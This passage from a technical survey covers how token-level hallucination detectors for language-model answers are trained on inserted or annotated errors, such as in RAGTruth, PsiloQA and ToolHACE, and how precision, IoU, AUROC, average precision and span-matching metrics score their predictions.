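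| Summaries, BERTS2S | 35.8 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

The last column is calculated from the share $p$ of tokens that are hallucinated. Marking every token as hallucinated gives a recall of 100% and a precision of $p$, so F1 is $2p/(1+p)$.

On translations, the trained detector scores far higher than every alternative. On summaries, it beats the three simple methods, mostly by a few points, but its F1 is no better overall than that of marking every token, which scores well because about half the tokens in these summaries are hallucinated. The detector still does better than chance, with precision 10 to 12 percentage points above $p$ for each summarizer, but F1 doesn't show this. Zhou and colleagues raised the summary scores to between 56.5 and 69.4 by also marking everything that the synonym method marks. That combination comes close to marking every token, since its recall is about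 90% and its precision is only a few points above $p$.

They attribute the weak results on summaries partly to RoBERTa's 512-token limit, which cut an average of 158 tokens from each article. Disagreement between annotators is a less likely cause, since their token-level agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was about 0.8 for summaries, compared with 0.56 for translations. In the translations, annotators had trouble telling ungrammatical wording from hallucination, and the patents were difficult to understand.

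### Checking translations and training on noisy ones

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on word-level quality estimation, an older task in which a model predicts which words of a translation a human editor would change. They trained XLM-RoBERTa on 13,442 English–German sentence pairs with labels from human editing, and separately on inserted errors in those same edited translations plus 50,000 others. The task's score is the F1 for good words multiplied by the F1 for bad ones. The model trained on human labels scored 46.7, ahead of the 44.0 that won the 2018 competition. The model trained on inserted errors scored 34.3, about 12 points lower despite its larger dataset, but this would still have beaten the third-placed entry. Editors also correct many errors that are not hallucinations, so the gap may be smaller for hallucination detection.

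A detector can be useful in training a translation model even if many of its labels are wrong, because each label affects only one token. Skipping the flagged tokens during training improved a patent translation model that had only 870 human-translated patent sentences. Adding random noise to the input sentences raised its BLEU score further, from 20.3 to 21.0. Deleting the flagged words from the training text worked less well than skipping them, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences.

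Ignoring flagged tokens during training also helped with Nepali–English and Sinhala–English sentence pairs collected from the web, where many translations do not match their originals. It beat the best entry in a 2019 competition on this data, although the top BLEU scores were only 7.4 and 8.1. With 10 million words of very noisy Sinhala–English text, ordinary training almost completely failed, scoring 0.14 BLEU, while ignoring flagged tokens scored 5.18. For Nepali, both methods got much worse beyond 2 million words, possibly because many of the added pairs were not in Nepali and English.

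### Errors written by a language model

BART fills blanks without being told what kind of error to make. Large language models can follow instructions, so later datasets use them to insert specific types of error. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines six types: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, a sentence that is false as a whole, an invented entity, a subjective statement and an unverifiable claim. These types were used to build training data for a detector called FAVA.

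ChatGPT first rewrote Wikipedia passages as blog posts, speeches, text messages and other genres to vary the style. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time and tagged each change. Finally, a program removed the tags to produce the faulty text and kept the tagged version as the detector's target output. This produced 35,074 examples and cost about $3,000 in model fees. The Wikipedia passages contain an average of 3.1 errors each.

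Inserting errors one type at a time matters because ChatGPT confused the types when asked for several at once. Human raters scored 50 examples from 0 to 2 on whether the errors fitted the instructions and whether they were realistic. Step-by-step insertion scored 1.66 for fitting the instructions and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for a single prompt requesting all the errors. Even the better method often produced errors that the raters did not find fully realistic.

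The mix of errors is also artificial. Wrong relations make up 20% of the inserted errors, but annotators found that they made up only 4.7% of the real errors from ChatGPT and 2.8% of those from Llama 2 70B. An even mix gives a detector more examples of rare error types to learn from, but it overstates how common those types are.

FAVA is a fine-tuned Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, not an encoder. It looks up Wikipedia passages and writes a corrected version of the text. Its results still show that a model can learn to detect some real errors by training on inserted ones. It reached an F1 of 79.6 at deciding which sentences of real ChatGPT answers contained an error, compared with 67.7 for the best of the other systems. Identifying individual errors was harder, and human checkers judged 56% of its detections correct.

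LettuceDetect's software includes a similar generator for training encoders. It takes a source, a question, a correct answer, a type of error and an "intensity" between 0 and 1, and prompts a language model to rewrite the answer with that type of error. For example, if the answer says the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen is 2,400 mg and the requested error is numerical, the model might change the dose to 3,200 mg.

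Thoresen and Smart (2026) used this generator in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* to build MultiWikiQHalluA, which covers 215 languages. They started from questions about Wikipedia articles and had GPT-5-mini introduce factual, temporal and numerical errors into the answers. They drew the error intensity at random with a mean of 0.2, so most errors should be subtle, though the intensity is only an instruction to the language model. Each language has 5,000 altered answers, and training uses them alongside the correct ones.

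Thoresen and Smart fine-tuned the small version of mmBERT into detectors for 30 European languages. Few annotated datasets exist for most of these languages, so training on inserted errors greatly extends coverage. On held-out inserted errors, the F1 for hallucinated tokens was 86.9 in Danish and 86.3 in German. They also ran the detectors on real answers from five generators. In Icelandic, the detector flagged 60% of the answers from the smallest generator, Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 7% in English. Qwen3-0.6B may hallucinate that much more in Icelandic, but the Icelandic detector may also raise more false alarms. Thoresen and Smart warn of this and call for checks against larger sets of human annotations.

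### Edits that determine the span

LettuceDetect's developers now use a different procedure for their newer datasets. KR Labs' *Data Generation Pipeline* explains that the generator's spans are only approximate because the software recovers them by comparing two complete answers. In the newer procedure, the language model proposes a small replacement and a program makes it. The replaced text is the span, so no comparison is needed.

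*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make 74,285 examples, half of them hallucinated, from code, tool output and structured documents. For example, in the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only the invented name `set_active_device` is labeled. The program rejects a replacement if the original text occurs more than once, if the change covers too much of the answer, or if the supposedly invented name already occurs in the source. About half of the attempts on code pass these checks. Labeled spans can still be too wide or invalid, even though the position of each change is known exactly. A review of 2,038 test examples on code tightened 235 spans and removed 23 invalid ones.

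Correct code often calls functions defined in files that the detector does not receive. The detector cannot tell these calls from invented ones using its input alone, yet the labels treat the two differently. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions to the source.

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, apply the same principle to answers that a language model bases on the output of a tool, such as a search engine or database. They often edit the tool output and leave the answer alone. In one example, the answer correctly reports that 30 analysts recommend buying Apple shares and 10 recommend holding them. Changing the tool output to 17 and 3 makes "30" and "10" hallucinations without touching a word of the answer. The dataset has four classes of error:

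- In an answer mismatch, the answer contradicts a value in the tool output. The edit usually changes the value in the tool output, as with the Apple shares.
- Overgeneration means unsupported content. The edit either deletes the supporting fields from the tool output or adds new sentences to the answer.
- A missing-tool error is an offer of something that no available tool can do, such as booking a restaurant. The edit adds this sentence to the answer.
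- Undergeneration means leaving out information that the user asked for, so it has no span.

Ten annotators reviewed 500 of the examples and agreed with between 90% and 97% of the labels, depending on the class.

### Clues left by the insertion

Even when the labels are correct, a detector can learn to rely on superficial patterns in the inserted errors. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99.0% of the missing-tool examples in their raw data ended with a sentence starting "Would you like...". A detector could find nearly all of these errors by looking for those three words, without checking which tools were available. The prompt for this class contains a worked example that begins the same way, and the language model probably copied it. Checking examples individually would not have revealed the problem, because each of these offers was a valid example of its class.

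Answer length was a clue to two more classes. Overgeneration adds text, which made answers longer than correct ones, and undergeneration removes text, which made them shorter. Ivanov and colleagues report no such clue for answer mismatches.

To repair the missing-tool class, they replaced the repeated phrase with varied wordings and added the same kinds of offers to correct examples, along with a tool that could carry them out. Whether an offer is an error now depends on the list of tools.

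To counter the length clue, they made "clean twins" of the faulty examples. Each twin keeps the same answer, but a language model rewrites the context to make that answer correct. For example, if an answer adds that a bridge has six lanes and this detail isn't in the tool output, the model adds it to the twin's tool output. For undergeneration, the model trims the tool output and the user's request until the short answer is complete.

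A twin makes the answer's wording and length useless as clues. Suppose a detector ignores the context and gives the words "six lanes" a probability $q$ of being hallucinated. It has to give them the same $q$ in both examples, although the correct label is 1 in one and 0 in the other. The average loss over the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log q+\log(1-q)\right]$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Only by reading the context can the detector do better. The more common kind of pair, with one context and two answers, does not have this effect. Thoresen and Smart train on such pairs, and a detector could still tell the two answers apart by some habit of GPT-5-mini's writing.

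The rewritten context in a twin could contain clues of its own, for example if the added facts look out of place in the tool output. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts may remain in their data. Training one detector on the answers alone and another on the contexts alone could reveal them, because neither should do better than chance if the data had no artefacts.

How much detectors relied on the repeated phrase is uncertain. *ModernBERT-large*, a model description by etomoscow on Hugging Face, reports that a detector built on the larger ModernBERT had an F1 of 99 on missing-tool spans in an earlier dataset from the same research group. On the final ToolHACE data, a detector built on the same encoder scored 71. Such a drop would be expected if the first detector had relied mostly on the repeated phrase, but the second test also required a closer match between spans, and the data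 differed in other ways.

Other datasets try to filter out clues during construction. Language models sometimes include hint words such as "incorrect" in the errors they insert. Kovács and colleagues reject replacements that contain such words, but a filter like this catches only the clues that its developers anticipated.

### What inserted errors can teach

Inserted errors are most useful for teaching a detector to compare an answer with its source. A changed date or dose contradicts the source in the same way whether a program inserted it or a model generated it. Developers can also choose how many examples of each type of error to include. Belikova and Rykov caution that good results on constructed errors may not carry over to natural ones.

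In translation, the objection is that inserted errors differ in kind from real hallucinations. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reviews a 2023 critique which found that real hallucinations are often repeated phrases or sentences partly or wholly detached from the source. Refilling a few words in a good translation rarely produces such errors. The critique also found that the translation model's own confidence often worked as well as more complex measures.

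ToolHACE allows a rough comparison for tool-based answers. Ivanov and colleagues collected real answers from four open-weight generators and had language models label the errors:

| Type of error | Share of real errors | Share of inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | 32.7% | 22.2% |
| Overgeneration | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Missing tool | 23.3% | 32.2% |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2% | 10.6% |

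They consider the two mixes closely aligned, but similar proportions do not mean that the errors are alike in wording or difficulty. The "Would you like..." examples would have appeared just as well aligned in this table. Undergeneration is also the most common type of real error, and no method that labels answer tokens can mark it.

Constructed errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *TinyLettuce* (KR Labs, 2025) tested the smaller LettuceDetect model, which had been trained only on human-labelled answers, on both kinds. The model reached an F1 of 87.6 in deciding which answers contained an inserted error, and 76.1 for natural errors in RAGTruth. But half of the answers in the first test were hallucinated, a larger share than in RAGTruth, which alone would raise the F1 somewhat.

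*HalluPeer* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, provides evidence in favour of training on inserted errors. Its detectors were trained on errors inserted by one language model, and their token-level F1 changed by no more than 0.02 on errors from two other models, so they had evidently not just learned the first model's style. However, all three models followed the same instructions, so the detectors may have relied on clues that came from the instructions and would have been present in every test.

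The same work tested a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, trained only on inserted errors, on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The detector found all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or roughly 250, so only about one in 14 of its warnings was correct. Errors can be rare in real use, whereas half of the examples in a constructed dataset may contain them. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable on the dataset can therefore produce far more false alarms than true detections in real use. For this reason, KR Labs combines its constructed data with answers containing natural errors, partly to check that its detectors have learned more than how the errors were inserted.

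## Training labels from annotated model output

Labels can also come from errors that models made on their own. Developers collect answers to ordinary prompts, and then people or another model mark the hallucinated spans. This avoids the clues that inserted errors leave behind, but the annotator has to find each error and decide where it starts and ends.

### Human labels: RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the dataset behind LettuceDetect. Its developers gave 2,965 prompts to six models and kept one answer from each, which makes 17,790 answers. Every prompt includes a source, and there are three tasks:

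- For question answering, there are 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages.
- For data-to-text writing, the model turns a structured record of a restaurant or bar, plus up to three customer reviews, into a short overview. There are 1,033 of these.
- For summarization, there are 943 news articles.

The test set has 150 prompts from each task, or 2,700 answers, and the training set has the other 15,090 answers. All six answers to a prompt are in the same set, so a detector is never tested on a source it was trained on.

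The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six answers on one page, marked the hallucinated spans and gave each span one of four types:

| Type | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
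| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | They later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. The line between evident and subtle is blurry. One example of subtle baseless information is an answer that says happy hour runs from 4 pm to 7 pm, when the source only praises the happy hour and mentions no times.

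Annotators also marked additions that may well be true, because models often get such details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. A flag identifies these spans, which make up 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering. Developers who accept true additions can drop these spans before training. Another flag identifies 1,642 spans in which a model treated an empty field in a business record as a "no".

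Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and answers whose labels differed considerably went to a third review. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. If both annotators flagged 43% of answers, they would agree on 51% by chance, and 91.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.83. Niu and colleagues do not explain how closely two spans had to match to count as agreement.

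One of their examples shows why spans are harder to agree on. The source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, and the answer gives 20 to 32. The annotated span is "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", but another careful reader might have marked only the two numbers.

The six generators differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. The table below gives the percentage of answers with at least one marked span. Shen's *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) provides the rates for question answering, covering 5,767 of the 5,934 answers. The other rates are calculated from Niu and colleagues' published counts.

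| Generator | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.4 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4 | 83.5 | 22.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 95.2 | 31.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 86.0 | 46.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3 | 92.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers in RAGTruth but only about a tenth of the hallucinated ones. A detector trained on this dataset therefore learns mostly from the errors of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, open models from 2023. Some of the hallucination rates also depend heavily on the labelling rules. In GPT-4's business overviews, 59% of the marked spans come from the rule about empty fields.

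In question answering and summarization, naturally occurring hallucinations cluster towards the end of the output, so a detector could reduce its loss by assigning later tokens a higher probability of hallucination, regardless of the source.

### Machine labels: PsiloQA

RAGTruth covers only English, and human annotation is slow. Rykov and colleagues used GPT-4o as the annotator instead and built PsiloQA (2025), a question-answering dataset in 14 languages. The procedure has four steps:

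1. GPT-4o receives a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions with reference answers: one easy, one medium and one hard.
2. Another model answers each question without the passage. It has to rely on what it learned in training, so it often gets facts wrong. The 24 models in this role are all open, and none has more than about nine billion parameters.
3. GPT-4o compares the answer with the passage and the reference answer, then copies it out with tags around the wrong words. The prompt asks for short, precise spans.
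4. Filters discard faulty items. Simple rules catch broken tags and copies that changed the answer's wording. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, removes refusals, questions of opinion and questions that make no sense without the passage, such as "Where is this located?"

In one example, the passage gives the dates of the lithographer Lillian Richter as 1915–2000. Asked when she was born, a model answered 1932.

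The filters removed 6,575 items and left 63,792 for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. English has the most items, with nearly 23,000, and German has the fewest, with about 1,500.

The errors are natural, but unlike those in RAGTruth, they come from misremembering facts rather than misreading a document, because the generators never saw the passage. The detector does receive the passage, so this is still source-based detection. The range of generators is also narrow outside English. In ten of the 14 languages, a single model wrote all the answers, so the errors in each of those languages reflect that model's typical mistakes.

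### What a high share of errors may teach a detector

About 14,000 of PsiloQA's answers, roughly a fifth, contain no hallucination. Around 50,000 contain exactly one hallucinated span, and most spans are shorter than five words. A detector could do well on this data by assuming that every answer has one error and marking the most suspicious name or date.

A detector that assumes errors are as common as in its training data would raise even more false alarms than any detector does when errors are rare. Suppose 80% of the answers in the training data contain a hallucination (odds of 4 to 1), but the detector then checks a generator that hallucinates in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9). If nothing else changes, the detector's odds are 36 times too high. When it puts the chance of an error at 95%, or 19 to 1, the true odds are 19 to 36, or about 35%.

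Results from Ivanov and colleagues partly support this worry. They trained ModernBERT on the English part of PsiloQA and tested it on answers based on tool output. The large version had an F1 of 4.6 for recognizing correct answers and the small version 0.2, because both flagged errors in nearly all of the correct answers. But the same encoders scored about 69 after training on Glaive, a collection of tool-use dialogues, with errors inserted, even though only 14% of those training examples were correct.

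The base rate therefore can't be the whole explanation. Like the test data, the Glaive examples contain tool calls and structured output, whereas PsiloQA's sources are Wikipedia prose. Perhaps a detector falls back on the base rate when its input is unlike its training data. One way to add correct answers to PsiloQA is to give the generators the passage for some questions.

### The cost and accuracy of GPT-4o's labels

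Labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o cost about $535, or under one cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues estimate that the human labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part, which has less than a tenth as many answers, cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer. They also describe PsiloQA as more than 17 times cheaper, which matches neither the totals nor the costs per answer.

The $3,000 figure is a rough guess, since Niu and colleagues published only the hourly pay. It is probably too low, because at $25 an hour it would pay for only 120 hours of work. That would have given each of the two annotators less than four minutes per page. Each page had a source and six answers, about 950 words in all, so they would barely have had time to read it once.

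To check GPT-4o's labels, three people with master's degrees marked 100 English answers from the test set. Agreement was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both labellers marked divided by the number that either marked. Pairs of annotators averaged 76.8 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 71.0 against the annotators' combined labels.

These two figures are not quite comparable, because the combined labels include every character that any of the three people marked, which puts a labeller told to keep spans short at a disadvantage. Average precision (AP), which measures how well scores rank hallucinated characters above the others, gave the opposite order, with 84.3 for GPT-4o and 80.1 between annotators. With only 100 answers, the margin of error is up to 9.8 points, so the check can't distinguish GPT-4o from a human annotator. The check also left out the other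 13 languages, and Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's proficiency varies between languages.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test answers in PsiloQA, so a detector trained on PsiloQA is scored as correct on the test set when it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes. Testing on labels from another source avoids this problem. On Mu-SHROOM's human-labelled English answers, training on PsiloQA worked better than training on the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

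### Replacing the human labels in RAGTruth

PsiloQA and RAGTruth differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of who did the labelling. A better test would keep the same answers and change only the labels. ZaandaTeika's *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1*, a model description on Hugging Face, reports a test close to this for a detector called RAGHal.

ZaandaTeika took RAGTruth's training answers without their human labels and had gpt-oss-120B mark the unsupported spans. The same model then reviewed the marks with a stricter prompt that let it remove spans but not add them. For summaries, a DeBERTa model trained on sentence comparison removed further spans if they appeared to follow from the source. ZaandaTeika trained the large ModernBERT on the resulting 14,633 labelled answers. The large LettuceDetect uses the same encoder but was trained on the human labels.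 Both detectors' scores on RAGTruth's human-labelled test set are below.

| Detector | Training labels | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | human | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| RAGHal | machine | 78.2 | 55.1 |

With machine labels, the F1 was one point lower for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination and almost four points lower for locating it. The true gap may be wider, because the RAGTruth test set was also RAGHal's validation set. ZaandaTeika scored the model on it twice per epoch and used the whole-answer F1 to decide when to stop training, which favours a version that happens to do well on the test answers. The pipeline also used five human-labelled examples in its question-answering prompt.

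RAGHal is weakest on summaries, where it finds only 32% of the hallucinated text. The two removal steps may have left too many errors unmarked in the training data. But summaries are also hard for detectors trained on human labels. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on RAGTruth found 31%.

### Combining several labellers

A single labelling model passes its blind spots on to the detector. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by pooling labels from four language models, in this case for mistakes in mathematical solutions. Each model marks every solution several times. If $a_i^{(k)}$ is the share of passes in which model $k$ marked token $i$, the training label is

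$$\bar a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,a_i^{(k)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k=1$$

The label is therefore a number rather than a yes or no. The weights $w_k$ minimize the squared error between these labels and reference labels on a small validation set. The reference labels come from GPT-5 and o3, two stronger models that would cost too much to use on all the training data.

On solutions with errors, the pooled labels had a token-level F1 of 60.2 against the reference labels with equal weights and 78.2 with fitted weights. Detectors trained on the weighted labels also did better than one trained on the labels of o4-mini, the strongest of the four models. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test solutions, so these gains measure agreement with two models, though human raters gave a sample of the reference labels 4.6 out of 5. The detectors are fine-tuned Qwen3 decoders, but the labelling method would suit an encoder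 just as well.

Language models also misquote the text they label. On average, only 64% of the fragments that the four models marked matched the solution exactly, with a range from 27% to 96%. Min and colleagues had o4-mini correct the quotations in up to three rounds, which raised the average to 98%. PsiloQA's filters instead discard an answer if GPT-4o's copy differs from the original.

A labelling model also needs the complete source. Ivanov and colleagues had two language models label their 9,163 natural answers but cut each tool output to 2,500 characters, so the models may have marked correct statements as unsupported.

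### How much labelled data is needed

There are few learning curves for hallucination detectors. The available results suggest that an encoder needs several thousand labelled answers to be useful, and that the gains become small somewhere in the tens of thousands. None of these results directly tests how an encoder's accuracy grows with the number of token-labelled natural errors in one language.

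The clearest learning curve is for classifying whole answers rather than tokens. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa on different fractions of HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT was prompted to write the hallucinated answers.

| Training answers | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1 |
| 5,300 | 70 |
| 10,500 | 82 |
| 21,000 | 95 |

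Chundru and Biswas conclude that about 5,000 examples are enough for a usable detector. This seems optimistic, because half of the answers in HaluEval are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would score 67. The score of 1, which means that the detector flagged almost nothing, may be equally misleading. With so few examples, three epochs are only about 400 training steps, and longer training might have helped. Their main experiment gives 91.5 for the full training set, not 95, so differences of a few points between runs mean little.

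Min and colleagues trained token-level detectors on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of their data from one collection of mathematical problems. Accuracy rose steadily up to about half the data, then much more slowly. Their full training set, which adds two other collections, has about 49,000 solutions, so the slowdown began below 25,000 solutions.

PsiloQA provides indirect evidence for encoders. Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT on each language separately and then on all 14 together. If a language's own data were enough, adding data from the other 13 should make little difference.

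| Language | Answers in that language | Change in IoU from adding the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| German | about 1,500 | +15.3 |
| Arabic, Basque, French, Italian, Spanish | 2,000–2,500 each | +9.2 on average |
| Persian | about 3,700 | +7.2 |
| Catalan, Chinese, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Swedish | 5,000–7,000 each | +6.5 on average |
| English | nearly 23,000 | −1.4 |

On this evidence, 5,000 to 7,000 answers are too few and 23,000 are enough for this kind of question. The trend is only approximate because the languages also differ in their generators and in the amount of text used to pretrain mmBERT.

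When there are very few labels, the choice of encoder can matter more than the exact number of labels. Chundru and Biswas trained encoders on 484 labelled scientific claims. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on medical papers, reached an F1 of 63, while DeBERTa reached 49, although the test set had only 106 claims.

Detectors that use the generator's internal state can work with far fewer labels. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a linear classifier that takes its input from the attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Trained on 50 hallucinated and 50 non-hallucinated tokens, it reached an AUROC of 0.936 (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), within 0.033 of its score with the full training data. Such a classifier has few parameters to learn because the generator has already done most of the computation, whereas a fine-tuned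 encoder has to learn from its labels how to compare an answer with a source.

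## How token and span predictions are scored

A detector's score depends on how closely the text it marks matches the text annotators marked. Measures differ in how they treat inexact matches, so the same prediction can score 0 on one measure and 1 on another.

### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

Let $H$ be the set of tokens that the annotator marked as hallucinated and $D$ the set that the detector marked. Then

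$$P=\frac{|D\cap H|}{|D|},\qquad R=\frac{|D\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|D\cap H|}{|D|+|H|}$$

Precision $P$ is higher when a detector raises fewer false alarms, and recall $R$ is higher when it misses fewer hallucinations. F1 is high only if both are high.

Token-level F1 depends on the tokenizer, which makes it hard to compare detectors that use different ones. Suppose the bridge answer gives the year as 1936 instead of 1932, and the annotator marks "1936" while the detector marks "in 1936". If the year is one token, one of the detector's two tokens is right and F1 is 0.67. If the tokenizer splits the year into "19" and "36", two of three are right and F1 is 0.80, although the marked text is the same. Many benchmarks therefore count characters. Four of the seven characters in "in 1936", including the space, are right, so precision is 0.57, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.73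 with any tokenizer.

Written as a formula, character IoU is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|D\cap H|}{|D\cup H|}$$

Here $D$ and $H$ are sets of characters, and the bridge answer scores 4/7, or 0.57. For a single answer, IoU and character F1 contain the same information, because $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. Both measure overlap without distinguishing a detector that marks too much from one that marks too little. If the annotator instead marked "in 1936" and the detector "1936", precision and recall would swap values, but IoU and F1 would stay the same.

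When neither the reference annotation nor the prediction contains any marked characters, IoU is 0/0, so its value has to be set by convention. Mu-SHROOM, the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), sets it to 1. If the reference has no marked characters and the prediction marks even one, the score is 0.

Min and colleagues compute F1 only on solutions with errors. For correct solutions, they report the share of tokens the detector leaves unmarked. On one set of mathematical problems, their smallest and largest detectors have almost the same F1 (63.6 and 64.6), but the smallest wrongly marks 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 1.3% for the largest.

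### Accuracy and AUROC when few tokens are hallucinated

Accuracy is the share of tokens or characters with the right label. When hallucinations are rare, it can rank a useless detector above a useful one. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, report that only 4.1% of the characters in RAGTruth's test answers for question answering and summarization are hallucinated. A detector that marks nothing would be 95.9% accurate on these answers, with a recall and F1 of 0. A detector that finds 80% of the hallucinated characters and wrongly marks 10% of the others would be 89.6% accurate.

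AUROC evaluates the detector's scores directly, so it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated character gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(s^+=s^-)$$

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated text above sound text. It does not depend on how common hallucinations are, so it is misleading when they are rare. If the detector in the example above gives only two scores, high for the characters it marks and low for the others, its AUROC is 0.85, which looks strong. But in 100,000 characters, the detector correctly marks 3,280 and wrongly marks 9,590, so three quarters of the marked text is sound.

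Average precision reveals these false alarms. It goes down the ranking from the most suspicious character and adds up the precision at each point where recall rises:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_n P_n\,(R_n-R_{n-1})$$

AP rewards a detector for having few sound characters near the top of its ranking.

| Share of characters hallucinated | AUROC | AP | AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 0.85 | 0.21 | about 0.04 |
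| 50% | 0.85 | 0.81 | about 0.50 |

Rykov and colleagues chose AP for PsiloQA partly because it handles this imbalance. The last column shows that an AP score is still hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text is hallucinated.

AP also doesn't measure how well the threshold was chosen. Suppose only "1936" is labelled as hallucinated, and the detector gives it a score of 0.82, "in" 0.6 and everything else less than 0.5. AP is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the user sees "in 1936" marked, and IoU is 0.57. On PsiloQA's French answers, FActScore, which has GPT-4o check an answer fact by fact, reached an AP of 71.1 and an IoU of 10.2. Rykov and colleagues interpret such gaps as evidence that detectors struggle with exact boundaries, but a poor threshold could also produce them. They fixed FActScore's threshold at 0.5 but tuned those of the uncertainty-based methods for each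 language.

Mu-SHROOM scores confidence by the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later competition in the same series that keeps both this correlation and IoU. The two scores can differ widely. One Mu-SHROOM team had a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03, so its probabilities were informative but the spans it submitted hardly matched the annotated ones.

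### Matching whole spans

Other measures count spans instead of characters. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of annotated spans and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of detected ones. Exact span F1 is

$$F_1^{\text{exact}}=\frac{2\,|\mathcal{D}\cap\mathcal{G}|}{|\mathcal{D}|+|\mathcal{G}|}$$

where a detected span counts only if it starts and ends exactly where an annotated one does. It rewards perfect boundaries and nothing else. In the bridge example "in 1936" scores 0, just as "503" would.

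Belikova and Rykov propose a more tolerant measure, Span Coverage F1, for cases where an annotated span marks roughly where the error is and a narrower prediction would be equally acceptable. Its precision is the share of detected spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span. Its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one detected span. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

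| Annotator marks | Detector marks | Character F1 | Character IoU | Exact span F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | in 1936 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| in 1936 | 1936 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 |
| in 1936 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |

Span Coverage F1 gives the first two rows opposite scores because the detected span extends beyond the annotated one in the first row but fits inside it in the second. The third row shows a weakness of the measure, since marking a single digit earns a perfect score. Belikova and Rykov tested this on real annotations by predicting one character inside every reference span. These predictions got a perfect Span Coverage F1 although they covered only 3.1% of the hallucinated characters on average, with an IoU of 0.031. Belikova and Rykov recommend also reporting character F1 or IoU when the extent of a span matters.

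### How far annotators agree on boundaries

Mu-SHROOM's guidelines told annotators to mark the minimum number of characters, but this left room for judgement. To measure how much, Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators on each of the 154 English test answers, which had 1,665 sets of spans in total, about 11 per answer. They left out pairs with identical spans and pairs in which either annotator had marked nothing. In 22.3% of the remaining 6,280 pairs, both annotators had marked the same number of spans and one annotator's spans lay inside the other's, so they had found the same errors and disagreed only about how much text to include. The remaining pairs had other differences, such as spans that overlapped only in part or were in different places.

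They then scored each annotator's spans against the other annotators' labels, as if that annotator were a detector. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or every character that at least one of them had marked.

| Measure | Against the majority | Against everything marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
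| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

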